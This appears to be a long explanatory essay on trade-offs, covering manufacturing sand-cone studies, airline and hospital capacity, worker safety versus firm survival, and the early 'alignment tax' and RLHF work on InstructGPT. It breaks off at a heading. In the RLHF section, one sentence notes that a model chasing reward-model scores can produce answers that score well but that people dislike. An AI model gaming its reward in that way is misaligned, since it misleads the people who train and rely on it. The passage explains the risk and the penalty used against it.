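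Boon-itt and Wong offer a similar explanation for Thailand, where many factories belong to multinational companies that moved production there to save money. They suggest that mass production and low stocks may make low cost easier to achieve there than flexibility. They also cite earlier research in which most Thai manufacturers started with quality programmes and turned to delivery later. That research is better evidence about the first two steps than the survey, because it concerns what the companies did and when. But an order companies choose because it is easiest, or because customers demand low prices, need not give the best final result.

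A 2012 study by Sum, Singh and Yeng found no evidence for the sand cone among manufacturers in five Asia-Pacific countries. Boon-itt and Wong say early in their article that this study did not test Nakane's order, the sand cone's main rival, but in their discussion they cite it as an earlier finding in favour of that order. If the first description is right, the study counts against the sand cone but does not support Nakane's order.

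Researchers disagree about which order is standard. *A hybrid model of competitive capabilities* gives the traditional sequence as quality, delivery, cost efficiency and flexibility, which is Nakane's order. It also says that tests have not fully supported the cumulative model, and it proposes combining accumulation with trade-offs.

### Tests since 2020

Vilkas and colleagues asked why only about half of all plants fit the sand cone. They used a 2018 telephone survey of 500 manufacturing sites in one European country, 60% of them with fewer than 20 employees. Managers compared their own site with its competitors on each dimension and ranked what mattered most for competing. Among the 248 sites that ranked quality first, all three links in the model were statistically significant, with coefficients of 0.47, 0.42 and 0.52. Among the 48 that ranked price first, only the link from quality to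 delivery was significant, and the other two coefficients were close to zero.

Half the sites ranked quality first, and about half the plants in earlier studies fitted the sand cone. Vilkas and colleagues suggest that managers' priorities may explain the fit, but acknowledge that the match may be a coincidence. It probably is, because moderate correlations alone produce a share of about half.

The contrast between the groups is also less certain than it looks. With only 48 sites, a real but modest link can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Some of the significance values look misplaced. The appendix lists a difference of 0.105 between quality-first and price-first sites as significant, but a difference of 0.45 between the same two groups as far from significant.

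If the positive links come from slack, meaning that factories still have room to improve, they should weaken among factories close to the frontier. Vilkas and colleagues used capacity as a stand-in for the frontier and compared 167 sites that ran at more than 90% of capacity with 246 that ran below it. The sand cone links were about equally strong in both groups. This is only weak evidence against the idea that slack fully explains the links, because a factory can run its machines at full capacity and still waste material, make faulty parts and keep far too much stock.

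Vilkas, Stankevice and Rauleckas (2020), in *Extending cumulative capability models*, added innovation as a fifth dimension, again with 500 manufacturers. A model that put innovation before the other four dimensions fitted better than one that made it another step in the sequence. So quality was no longer at the base once innovation was included, much as in Bortolotti and colleagues' study. Neither result proves that innovation or fitness has to come first, since both studies inferred the order from models fitted to survey data. But they strengthen the case that quality's place at the base depends on which dimensions researchers include.

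### One manager rating everything

In most of these surveys, the same person rates all four dimensions. Boon-itt and Wong asked one manager at each plant how strongly they agreed with statements such as "We provide reliable delivery to our customers". Managers will tend to agree with all of the statements if they are proud of the company and disagree if they are discouraged, so the ratings can rise and fall together even if actual performance does not.

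This bias could be large enough to produce the results. Suppose the four kinds of performance are unrelated, but half of the variation in each rating comes from the manager's general outlook. Every pair of ratings will then have a correlation of 0.5, and 53% of the plants will appear to fit the sand cone, as in the earlier calculation. If a third of the variation comes from outlook, the correlations will be about 0.33. Four of the six correlations in the Thai survey were between 0.29 and 0.35.

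Boon-itt and Wong checked for this with Harman's one-factor test, which tests whether a single factor accounts for most of the variation in the answers. They found no such factor and concluded that the bias was not a problem. But the test could miss an outlook that accounts for a third of the variation, and such an outlook could still create correlations as large as most of those they found.

There is some sign of this bias elsewhere in the field. Bortolotti and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that Boyer and Lewis found a "halo effect" in a 2002 study of plants' stated priorities. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking a different manager about each dimension, or better still, by using records of faulty parts, late deliveries and unit costs. The common causes that Mapes identified, such as steadier processes, would still affect those records, but they are features of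 the factory rather than of the person answering the questions.

The averages in the Thai survey are hard to interpret for a related reason. On a five-point scale, managers gave average scores of 4.11 for quality, 4.09 for delivery, 3.69 for flexibility and 3.23 for cost, the same order as in the sand cone model. But managers can more easily agree that their products are reliable than that their prices are as low as any competitor's, so the averages may reflect the wording of the statements as much as how the factories perform.

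### The average of two decades of studies

Rosenzweig and Easton (2010), in *Tradeoffs in Manufacturing?*, combined two decades of this research in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They found that manufacturers, on average, do not report trade-offs among quality, delivery, flexibility and cost. The results varied with how a study measured these dimensions, whether it looked at programmes that companies had put in place, and whether it examined plants or some other unit. Most of the studies were cross-sectional, comparing many companies or plants at one point in time.

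Later researchers often describe the result more strongly. Wiengarten and colleagues write that trade-offs "do not seem to exist" in the meta-analysis, and Boon-itt and Wong cite it as evidence that only a few manufacturers face them. But the finding is only about what managers report. Combining many studies makes the average correlation more precise, but if managers' self-ratings inflate the correlations in most of the studies, the average will be inflated too.

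Sarmiento, Sarkis and Byrne (2010) go further in *Manufacturing capabilities and performance*, which reviews the studies that claim to test the trade-off model or its rivals and concludes that their methods do not address the model's core principles. Part of the argument concerns the difference between internal and external reference measures. A factory uses an internal reference when it compares its costs with last year's, and an external one when it compares them with a competitor's.

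Skinner's trade-off is a claim about the choices open to one factory. Suppose a factory has fewer faults and lower costs than all its competitors. In a survey that compares factories, it will rate highly on both and count as evidence against trade-offs. If it then slows its machines to make more precise parts and its unit costs rise by 5%, it has made a trade-off. But it may still have the lowest costs, in which case a second survey would give it the same high ratings.

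*Zero-sum and frontier trade-offs* suggests looking for trade-offs of this kind by running the usual correlations and then examining top performers and extreme cases more closely. Those cases would still need to be measured at more than one time, because a factory that leads on quality but not on cost may have given up low costs to get there or may never have had them.

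## Ten airlines followed for eleven years

Lapré and Scudder (2004), in *Performance Improvement Paths in the U.S. Airline Industry*, followed the ten largest US airlines from 1988 to 1998 to find out whether a company near its frontier faces harder choices than one with room to improve. A survey that rates each company only once cannot show this. US airlines report their costs and traffic to the government, which also counts passengers' complaints, so the researchers did not have to rely on managers' ratings.

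They measured quality by complaints per 100,000 passengers, and cost by inflation-adjusted operating expense per available seat mile (one seat flown one mile, occupied or not). They compared each airline's two measures with those from the year before. They counted a year as a trade-off if one measure improved while the other got worse, and as a joint improvement if both improved. They left out years in which both got worse.

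### Measuring distance to the frontier

The theory of performance frontiers predicts trade-offs near the asset frontier. An airline's main asset is its fleet, so Lapré and Scudder judged closeness to the frontier by how intensively each airline used its aircraft compared with similar airlines. Nand and ONeill (2022), in *Examining Strategy Improvements in Hospitals*, later borrowed the method and set out the formula:

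distance = (highest utilisation so far − this airline's utilisation) ÷ (highest utilisation so far − lowest utilisation so far)

"So far" covers every airline in the group and every year up to the one in question. The distance is 0 for an airline that matches the group's record and 1 for one at the group's lowest level. If similar airlines have kept their aircraft in the air for between 8 and 12 hours a day, an airline that manages 11 hours is at a distance of 0.25.

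Lapré and Scudder had 76 airline-years to work with, 41 of them trade-offs and 35 joint improvements. They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome changes with another quantity. It works with the logarithm of the odds, and their estimate was:

log-odds of a trade-off = 1.022 − 2.085 × distance

A log-odds value x corresponds to a probability of e^x ÷ (e^x + 1), where e is about 2.718. At the frontier, e^x is 2.78, so the probability is 2.78 ÷ 3.78, or about 74%.

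| Distance from the frontier | Predicted chance of a trade-off |
|---|---|
| 0 | 74% |
| 0.25 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.75 | 37% |
| 1 | 26% |

The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but its size is very uncertain. The coefficient of −2.085 has a standard error of 0.928, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3.9 to −0.3. The odds of a trade-off at the frontier could be anywhere from 1.3 to 50 times the odds at the greatest distance. Even this range is probably too narrow, because an ordinary logistic regression treats the 76 airline-years as independent, when they come from ten companies that all faced the same recessions and fuel prices.

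### What the distance measure can hide

The airline with the highest utilisation in its group is at distance 0 by definition, even if a better-organised airline could fly the same aircraft for longer. It may also waste labour or fuel. So the regression supports a narrower claim than the theory does. Airlines that use their aircraft heavily compared with similar airlines are more likely to gain on one measure and lose on the other.

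Timing is another difficulty, because Nand and ONeill's formula takes utilisation from the same year as the outcome. If an airline adds an extra daily flight for each aircraft, its fixed costs spread over more seat miles and its unit cost falls, but the tighter schedule causes more delays and complaints. The airline moves towards the frontier and shows a trade-off in the same year. That trade-off is real, but it comes from the move, and it is weak evidence about the options of an airline that has been near the frontier for years.

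Ten airlines with ten year-to-year changes each should give 100 observations, so 24 are missing, presumably because cost and quality both got worse in those years. The 74% is therefore the chance of a trade-off in a year when at least one measure improved. If both measures got worse in half of all years near the frontier, the chance of a trade-off in any year there would be 37%.

If both measures worsened in all 24 missing years, they moved in the same direction 59 times out of 100 and in opposite directions 41 times. The airlines would have made 111 improvements out of a possible 200, and at that rate two unrelated measures would move in opposite directions at least 49 times. Cost and quality would therefore have moved together a little more often than expected by chance. Good management could explain this pattern, as could good and bad years for the whole industry.

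Many of the yearly changes in quality may be noise, because few passengers complain to the government. Infoplease's *Consumer Complaints Against Major U.S. Airlines by Airline, 2003* (2020) lists only 78 complaints about Alaska Airlines in 2003, from 15 million passengers. Chance alone would move a count that small by about nine in a typical year, and the method would record a fall from 78 to 70 as better quality. Random errors like these usually hide a link with distance rather than create one, so they do not explain the result, but they make any single airline's path hard to interpret.

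### Southwest, Alaska and the airlines that ended ahead

Southwest had low costs from the start and drew few complaints even before the study began. In 1985 it received 0.36 complaints per 100,000 passengers, against an average of 1.92 for 26 airlines, according to the Department of Transportation's *Consumer Complaint Report*. Alaska was known for good service but had much higher costs, which it cut in the 1990s as Southwest and other low-fare airlines entered its West Coast markets. *Balancing Operational Efficiency and Service Quality* (Parast, Golgeci and Golmohammadi, 2025), which covers 2003 to 2019, puts Alaska in the same low-cost group as Southwest.

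Alaska had good quality first and low costs later, as in the sand cone model. But a cheaper competitor would have pushed Alaska to cut costs then, whatever it had done about quality before. Southwest's history is just as hard to use as evidence, because the airline built its main strengths before anyone could observe their order.

Lapré and Scudder also compared the airlines' paths over the whole period. The airlines that ended up better on both cost and quality had at first improved quality more than cost. The researchers took this as support for the sand cone model, at least for airlines that still had room to improve.

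This finding is much weaker than the one about distance, because it is based on how the winners began. To learn whether starting with quality helps, a researcher has to compare how all the airlines that started with quality ended up with how all those that started with cost did. If the four airlines that finished ahead had all begun with quality, but so had the other six, the starting point would not explain why those four did better. And with only ten airlines, the comparison could reverse if one or two of them had different histories.

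Complaints can also fall much faster than costs. An airline can halve its complaints in two or three years, but no large airline can halve its unit cost that quickly. Early percentage gains will therefore tend to be larger in quality than in cost, whatever managers concentrate on.

Some of the early gains in quality were probably a return to normal, because the study began in 1988, just after a surge in complaints. Passengers filed 6,822 complaints about US airlines in August 1987, up from 1,041 a year earlier, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Consumer Complaints Against U.S. Airlines Increase Sevenfold* (1987). The Transportation Department blamed airline mergers for part of the increase. The total for that month was higher than for the whole of 1993, for which Infoplease's *Consumer Complaints Against Top U.S. Airlines by Category* (2020) gives 4,438. Northwest had the most complaints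 of any airline in August 1987, although its 1985 rate of 1.68 per 100,000 passengers was below average.

Costs changed at different times from complaints. Fuel was expensive in 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and unusually cheap in 1998. An airline that made no strategic choice could have seen complaints fall early in the period and costs fall late in it.

The end date also matters. Complaints about the top airlines rose from 7,994 in 1998 to 17,381 in 1999, so a study that ended one year later might have found different winners.

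### Complaints as a measure of quality

Lapré later found a deeper problem with the quality measure. Complaints would fairly measure the learning behind the sand cone model if they fell because airlines lost fewer bags and delayed fewer flights.

Lapré (2011), in *Reducing Customer Dissatisfaction*, used quarterly data on nine major US airlines over 11 years to separate how often service failed from how likely passengers were to complain to a third party when it did. Earlier research had found that dissatisfaction fell and then rose as airlines gained experience, and that this pattern differed between airlines. Lapré traced both findings to passengers' readiness to complain rather than to the number of service failures. Airlines did reduce their failures, but this did not lower dissatisfaction in the long term.

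An early fall in complaints may therefore mean that staff handled angry passengers better, or that passengers expected less, while flights were no more punctual. This makes complaints poor evidence that staff had learned to run the operation better. The problem matters less for the finding about distance, because passengers' annoyance at a crowded, overstretched airline itself harms the airline.

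Some airlines may have been better run throughout, the kind of common cause that Mapes proposed for British plants. Southwest's low complaint rate in 1985 and its rate of 0.14 in 2003, the lowest among the major airlines, both fit this explanation. A proper test would need a measure of management from before 1988, or an outside event that made some airlines work on quality first and others on cost first.

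### Later studies of airlines

*Testing an integrated model of operations capabilities* (Nand, Singh and Power, 2013) followed Australia's four major airlines and found similar results about the frontier. It measured delivery and flexibility as well as cost and quality, and estimated an asset frontier and an operating frontier for each airline. Airlines appeared to make trade-offs when the two frontiers were close together and to improve on several dimensions when their asset frontier was expanding quickly. There was only indirect evidence that airlines improved on several dimensions when they merely had a large gap to close. It is therefore unclear whether an airline can escape trade-offs through better management alone, or mostly does so by buying aircraft.

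Nand, Singh and Bhattacharya (2023), in *Examining trade-offs in the airline industry*, measured the frontier differently, using data envelopment analysis, which compares what each company gets out of its resources with the best results in the sample. Over ten years of Australian domestic flights, the efficient airlines traded off one dimension against another, and these trade-offs were associated with market success. A trade-off near the frontier may therefore be a sensible choice of what to be good at. Since Australia has few airlines, the two studies probably share much of their evidence.

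Newer American data are mixed. Parast and colleagues measured quality by punctuality, which avoids the trouble with complaints. Low-cost airlines with more passengers per employee were less punctual (a correlation of −0.23), while full-service airlines with more passengers per employee were more punctual (0.39). This fits the idea that trade-offs appear where a company has less slack, since the low-cost airlines carried about twice as many passengers per employee. But when Parast and colleagues measured efficiency by the share of seats filled, the correlation with punctuality was positive for low-cost airlines too (0.25).

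Their main test was whether pursuing efficiency and quality together lowers profit. This is separate from whether the two trade off, because an airline can raise both and still lose money. The estimated effect on profit was negative but not statistically significant.

### Hospitals close to capacity

Nand and ONeill applied the airline method to 17 large Australian hospitals between 2011 and 2016. Their measures were the rate of a serious bloodstream infection, for quality, and the cost of a standard unit of care. They say their results generally agree with Lapré and Scudder's, but the central pattern is the reverse. The six hospitals closest to the frontier improved on both measures, and the four furthest away got worse on both.

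This does not refute the airline result, because the study barely measures closeness to capacity. Nand and ONeill lacked good data on how heavily each hospital used its resources, so they substituted the share of emergency patients treated on time. An overloaded hospital will treat fewer patients on time and so appear to have plenty of slack. The reported distances are also hard to interpret, because the formula should give values between 0 and 1 but the three groups average 110.8, 126.8 and 160.0. And because Nand and ONeill grouped the hospitals by whether they had improved, comparing the groups cannot show that quality has to come first.

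*Stress on the Ward* (2013), a much larger study of German hospitals, measures both capacity and harm more directly. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes analysed the records of 82,280 patients in 83 hospitals with six dangerous conditions, including heart attacks, strokes and pneumonia. They counted the patients in each department every midnight and tested whether a fuller department raised a patient's risk of dying within a week of admission.

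They estimated that occupancy did not affect deaths until a department had filled 92.5% of its beds, after which deaths rose quickly. About 17% of the patients experienced such crowding, and it accounted for one in seven deaths among them, or 78 deaths. When beds run short, doctors may send healthier patients home early, which would leave sicker patients behind and make crowding look deadlier than it is. Kuntz and colleagues adjusted for this in their statistical models.

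Their explanation is that a hospital has several reserves. As it fills up, managers use spare beds, call in temporary staff and postpone planned operations, and nurses and doctors work harder. These measures protect the sickest patients until the reserves run out. Staff then start to cut corners, and stress causes them to make more mistakes.

This agrees with Lapré and Scudder that the trade-off appears near the limit. But in their equation the chance of a trade-off rises steadily as an airline approaches the frontier, whereas the German hospitals could treat more patients without a measurable rise in mortality until they reached a threshold. With 76 airline-years of data, Lapré and Scudder could hardly have told a steady rise from a threshold. The threshold also varies between hospitals. Niggli's *Excessive bed occupancy in hospitals leads to rising mortality* describes a University of Basel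 study in which smaller Swiss hospitals reached their capacity limit much earlier.

Kuntz and colleagues also estimated that extra staff who work only when a department approaches the threshold would save as many lives as a permanently staffed expansion, at 43% lower cost. By their estimate, sending patients to whichever nearby hospital had room would avoid about a third of the deaths from crowding, without adding beds or lowering average occupancy.

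## Worker safety and business performance

Hazards in factories and on building sites mostly endanger workers, whereas crowding in hospitals endangers patients. Researchers disagree about whether protecting workers helps or harms the business. Some expect a safe workplace to attract and keep good staff, who then improve the business. Others expect precautions to cost more than they save.

### Injury claims in Oregon

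In the largest study of this question, safer organisations were more likely to go out of business. *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues, 2020) followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon from 1989 to 2014. An organisation counted as surviving if it kept operating, even under a new owner. John Gray, a member of the team, explained in Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds* that most of them had expected safety to help survival.

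The researchers measured safety by disabling claims, which are insurance claims for injuries that keep someone off work for at least three days or seem likely to cause a permanent disability. They also looked at what the claims cost, since higher costs mean more frequent or more severe injuries. Counting only serious injuries makes under-reporting less of a problem, because employers can hide minor injuries more easily.

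Companies with claims survived up to 56% longer than those without. The advantage was greatest for large, older companies, while those with fewer than 30 employees gained little or nothing. High claims costs were more likely to harm the survival of young, small or fast-growing companies.

For companies with more than 100 employees, the advantage lasted until claims reached just over $9 million a quarter. In a company with 100 employees, that would be about $90,000 per employee each quarter. A benefit from injuries on that scale is implausible, and hardly any company has such costs, so the figure probably comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. Injuries themselves cannot keep a company in business, so they must accompany something else that does, such as savings on precautions or a heavy workload.

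### Busy companies have more accidents

A heavy workload could explain the result even if the surviving companies spent as much on safety as the ones that failed. Suppose two sawmills have the same number of employees and the same risk of injury per hour. Staff work 50 hours a week at the one with plenty of orders and 35 at the one that is short of them. The busy sawmill will have about 43% more injuries, and it is also less likely to close. Companies that are about to fail add to this pattern because they have little work in their last months, and therefore few injuries.

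Pagell and colleagues controlled for growth, staff turnover, output per worker, industry and calendar time. Output per worker should identify the busy sawmill, but some of the controls were proxies, which remove only part of the difference between busy and idle companies. Growth alone doesn't explain the result, since high claims were more harmful to fast-growing companies. But a mature company may meet extra demand with overtime instead of hiring, and claims and survival went together most strongly in mature companies.

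Anthony Veltri, another member of the team, treats workload as part of the explanation. In INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail*, he says that productivity and accidents both rise as work increases and slack shrinks. If managers choose to run the company this way, they are trading safety for survival, much as airlines near their frontier trade quality for cost. But if the extra work comes from customers, demand causes both the injuries and the survival. The busy sawmill could then put better guards on its saws, and its only loss would be what it spent on them.

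The researchers could not tell these explanations apart from their data. Rosbach (2020), in *Older, larger companies benefit from not investing in worker safety, study finds*, nevertheless reports that they could refute the idea that improving safety improves profits. This claim is too strong, because the researchers measured survival rather than profit, and compared companies by their injuries rather than by their efforts to prevent injuries.

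### The case that safety improves the whole business

David Michaels, who ran the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) from 2009 to 2017, holds almost the opposite view. In *How Workplace Safety Improves Performance* (2024), he calls worker safety and operational excellence "inseparable". His main example is the aluminium producer Alcoa, which was struggling when Paul O'Neill took over in 1987 and set a goal of zero injuries. To meet it, managers had to understand the production process and control it tightly, which also lowered costs and improved quality. Six years later, earnings per share had risen by more than 600%. Michaels's argument is the same as the sand cone argument, except that it puts safety at the base instead of quality.

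Michaels also describes a Massachusetts factory that makes games for Hasbro. Its managers and workers looked for hazards together under a voluntary OSHA programme, and the factory became much more productive. Hasbro executives told Michaels that the programme was a key reason they had not moved production to Asia. DuPont, by contrast, let its safety programme decline under pressure from investors to cut costs, and four workers died in a gas leak at one of its Texas plants.

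These cases show that a company can improve safety and performance together, but not how often this happens. Alcoa's problems in 1987 suggest that it had plenty of room to improve, and its earnings also depended on the price of aluminium. Michaels does not mention any factories that ran similar safety programmes and closed anyway.

Voluntary programmes are also hard to judge by their members' injury records. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, 2012), testimony to a congressional committee, gives the example of 100 firms with average injury rates that adopt a safety method that does nothing. Two years later, injuries have fallen at some of them by chance, and only those firms qualify to join the programme. The members then have few injuries and a record of improvement, even though the method had no effect.

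Michaels warns that injury rates contain no information about the risk of a catastrophe. On the day the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, BP executives were on board to give its workers an award for their low injury rate. The warning also applies to the Oregon study, because injury claims would likewise make a company look safe while the risk of a disaster was growing.

### Joint management in Ontario

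Pagell, Klassen and colleagues proposed in *Are safety and operational effectiveness contradictory requirements* (2015) that both views could be right, depending on how a factory is run. Safety and operations can conflict when separate departments of unequal standing manage them. The conflict should disappear under a joint management system, in which managers plan, measure and improve both together. For example, engineers who redesign a production line would consider injuries as well as speed.

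The idea came from earlier case studies of ten sites, summarised in *Managing Safety and Operations* (Robson, Tompa and colleagues, 2016). Four sites did well on both safety and operations, and the other six did poorly or moderately on both. Three of the four successful sites had started with a safety management system and extended it to operations. The fourth had started with its production system and made safety the most important measure within it. So a site did not have to start with safety to do well on both, although four sites are too few to show whether starting with safety usually helps.

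The researchers then surveyed 198 manufacturers in Ontario with at least 100 employees each, 18% of those they had contacted. Each firm's operations manager and safety manager separately answered questions about practices such as defining jobs clearly, controlling risks and talking to staff about safety. The operations manager also compared the firm's cost, quality, delivery and flexibility with its competitors'. The researchers took injury claims from the province's workers' compensation records and compared them with the industry average.

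Robson and colleagues grouped the firms by which managers reported strong joint practices. The table compares each group with the firms where both managers reported them, in units of roughly one standard deviation. The figures are adjusted for size, overtime, temporary workers and market conditions. Negative numbers in the four operations columns mean worse performance, and positive numbers in the last column mean more injuries.

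| Who reported strong practices | Firms | Cost | Quality | Delivery | Flexibility | Lost-time injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both managers | 95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Operations manager only | 36 | 0.07 | 0.07 | −0.17 | 0.01 | 0.28* |
| Safety manager only | 32 | −0.36 | −0.49* | −0.68* | −0.51 | −0.06 |
| Neither | 35 | −0.14 | −0.43* | −0.66* | −0.36 | 0.21 |

(* Statistically significant at the 5% level.)

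The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers that focus on both operations and safety don't have to sacrifice either* (2016) reports that firms with joint management of operations and safety performed about as well operationally as those where only the operations manager reported strong practices, and had fewer lost-time injuries. The study found no sign that attention to safety harmed operations or improved them. The researchers call the two goals "complementary", but the results show only that they are compatible.

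There is less support for the other half of the proposal, that separate management creates a conflict. Firms where only the operations manager reported strong practices had similar lost-time claims to firms where neither manager did (0.28 and 0.21). If good operations came at the expense of safety, the first group should have had clearly more injuries. Delivery was also about equally poor whether only the safety manager reported strong practices or neither did. Poor results on one goal therefore seem to have come from neglecting it rather than from pursuing the other one.

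The two middle groups are also a doubtful stand-in for separate departments, because they consist of firms whose two managers described largely the same practices differently. The operations manager rated both the practices and the results, which can cause the same bias as in the sand cone surveys. The injury records avoid this problem, and the injury comparison adjusts for each firm's claims in the previous two years.

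None of this rules out the Oregon result, because only firms still in business could answer the questionnaire. A manufacturer that had spent too much on safety and closed a year earlier would not be in the sample.

### Inspections by lottery

Random assignment can solve the problem of the busy sawmill. If a lottery determines which workplaces are inspected, the inspected and uninspected groups will, on average, have the same share of busy firms. They will also be alike, on average, in how well they are run and in ways nobody has thought to measure. Any later gap between the two groups must then come from the inspections or from chance.

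Ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected firms can make inspections look either less or more effective than they are. Inspectors often visit after an accident, which makes inspected workplaces look more dangerous. But injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year, so an inspection can appear to work even if it changed nothing.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some firms in hazardous industries for inspection. In *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that the agency had not chosen. They took their injury figures from workers' compensation claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make injuries appear to rise.

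Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. There was some evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years. The effects on the business were too small to detect:

| | Estimated effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

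A large loss of jobs is therefore unlikely, but sales could have fallen by several percent without the study detecting it. By 2006, about 18 of the inspected firms (4.4%) had closed, compared with about 23 of the others (5.6%). With so few closures, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of four percentage points in the closure rate to a rise of almost two.

The comparison was also not fully random. The US Department of Labor's review of the study rates the causal evidence as "moderate". The researchers knew which firms the agency had picked but not the list it had picked them from, so they chose comparison firms by matching industry, region and size. But the two groups had similar injuries and business results before the inspections, which makes a serious bias less likely.

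A federal inspection programme later allowed a cleaner test because OSHA's software had picked workplaces at random from known lists. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years, a difference just short of statistical significance. Being picked had no significant effect on sales, employment or survival.

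In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate that each inspection under the same programme prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. This is larger than the 3% partly because the 3% is the effect of the lottery picking a workplace, whether or not it was inspected. According to the paper's appendix, inspectors eventually visited 78% of the workplaces that the lottery had picked and 28% of the rest.

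These trials and the Oregon study conflict less than they appear to. The California firms had 34 employees on average, close to the size at which Oregon companies gained little from having claims. A 9% fall in injuries is also a much smaller change than the difference between a company with serious injuries and one with none. The trials show that a firm can make moderate improvements without obvious harm to the business, but they do not show what it would cost to prevent nearly all injuries.

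### Cheap and expensive hazards

The cost of safety also depends on the hazard. *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement* (Watson, 2025) contrasts two chemicals common on building sites. Employers can often protect workers from lead just by having contaminated clothing washed, but protecting them from methylene chloride requires air filtration systems that cost thousands of dollars each, plus monitoring and medical checks.

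In Watson's model, a firm that cares only about profit fixes a hazard if the net cost of doing so is no more than:

fine × chance of inspection ÷ (1 − chance of inspection)

The net cost of fixing a hazard is what the firm spends minus what it saves through fewer injuries. OSHA inspects fewer than 1% of workplaces a year, and the average fine is about $5,000. At a 1% chance of inspection, the expected fine is only about $50. A well-informed firm would therefore fix the hazards where the savings cover the expense and leave almost all the others.

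But managers face hundreds of safety rules and may misjudge which ones would save them money. An inspector who forces them to fix a hazard that is cheap to remove may therefore raise their profits. These missed savings are slack in the sense used for factories, and they could explain how Michaels's examples and the Oregon result can both be true.

Watson tested this using data from surprise inspections between 2000 and 2015, matching about 3,600 plants that received fines with similar plants that did not. About 1% of plants close in a typical year. Plants with fines below $100 per worker were 0.5 percentage points less likely to close than plants without fines, and plants with higher fines were 0.7 percentage points more likely to close. This pattern fits the explanation, but neither difference is significant at the 5% level when averaged over the years after the inspection. The fines were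 also not random, so plants with dangerous hazards may have been in worse shape for other reasons.

### Costs that fall on the workers

Even a perfectly informed firm will leave some hazards in place if other people bear most of the harm. Workers' compensation paid an average of $25,253 a year for injuries at the California firms. Using a national estimate of medical costs and lost earnings, Levine calculates that the full cost was roughly $183,000 per firm, so workers' compensation would have covered only about a seventh of it. Injured workers and their families bear much of the rest, and the estimate leaves out their pain and suffering.

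A 26% fall in these costs saves about $6,600 a year in compensation payments, but about $47,000 in total. The firm may also avoid indirect costs, such as stopped production and training for replacement workers. Levine uses a survey in which most executives put these at two to five dollars for every dollar of direct costs. This would raise the $6,600 saving to between $20,000 and $39,000, but the ratio is the executives' guess, not a measurement.

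If the precautions that achieve this cost $15,000 a year, society as a whole gains in either case. The firm also gains if the executives are right, but it loses more than $8,000 a year if indirect costs are negligible. The precautions could therefore make production smoother, leave sales unchanged and still slightly lower the firm's chance of survival.

Pagell and colleagues conclude from the Oregon data that the market alone does not produce safe workplaces. Gray's university concludes that regulation should make injuries more expensive for firms or reward firms for avoiding them. Either policy could make an unprofitable precaution profitable without any change in technology. Whether safety and business success conflict therefore depends partly on who pays for the harm. The same is true for AI developers whose systems can hurt people other than their customers.

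## The first language models trained on human feedback

AI developers are more likely to take a precaution if they give up little by doing so. Researchers discussed this trade-off for years before anyone measured it in a language model. Wiktionary lists a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano as the earliest use of the term *alignment tax*. Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written in 2017 about the development time that alignment would add.

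The tax can also be extra computing power, as markovial explains in *Alignment Tax*. A developer can sometimes buy more of it to avoid a loss in performance. The online encyclopaedia entry *alignment tax* summarises Christiano's distinction between getting developers to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and lowering it with better methods. The first measurements of the tax served the aim of lowering it.

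### A prompt instead of training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic first tested a method that involves no training. They wrote 14 conversations, totaling 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They placed this text before each request and compared the models' results with and without it. The seven models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (weights).

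On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models worse but the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models better. Askell and colleagues think it confused the small ones. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size, but changing the test's format affected scores much more.

The prompt also made the models' text less toxic, and when the input was toxic, the improvement grew with model size. None of the 14 conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models with the prompt did better at choosing harmless answers. So a large model could become somewhat safer with almost no loss of capability, but Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might reduce capability more.

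### How training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of those stronger methods because it changes the model's weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers to about 13,000 requests from customers and the contractors themselves. It then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples.

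Next, for each of 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a given request. The difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. If one answer scores one point higher, people should prefer it about 73% of the time.

In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to 31,000 requests, and the training algorithm adjusted its weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only an imitation of the contractors, so a language model that chases its scores too hard can end up with answers that score well but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had trained on demonstrations:

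adjusted score = reward − β × log(probability of the answer now ÷ probability of the answer at the start)

Their default β was 0.02. If training makes a long answer a million times more probable than at the start, the logarithm of that ratio is about 13.8 and the penalty is about 0.28. The change improves the total score only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty.

### Lower scores after training

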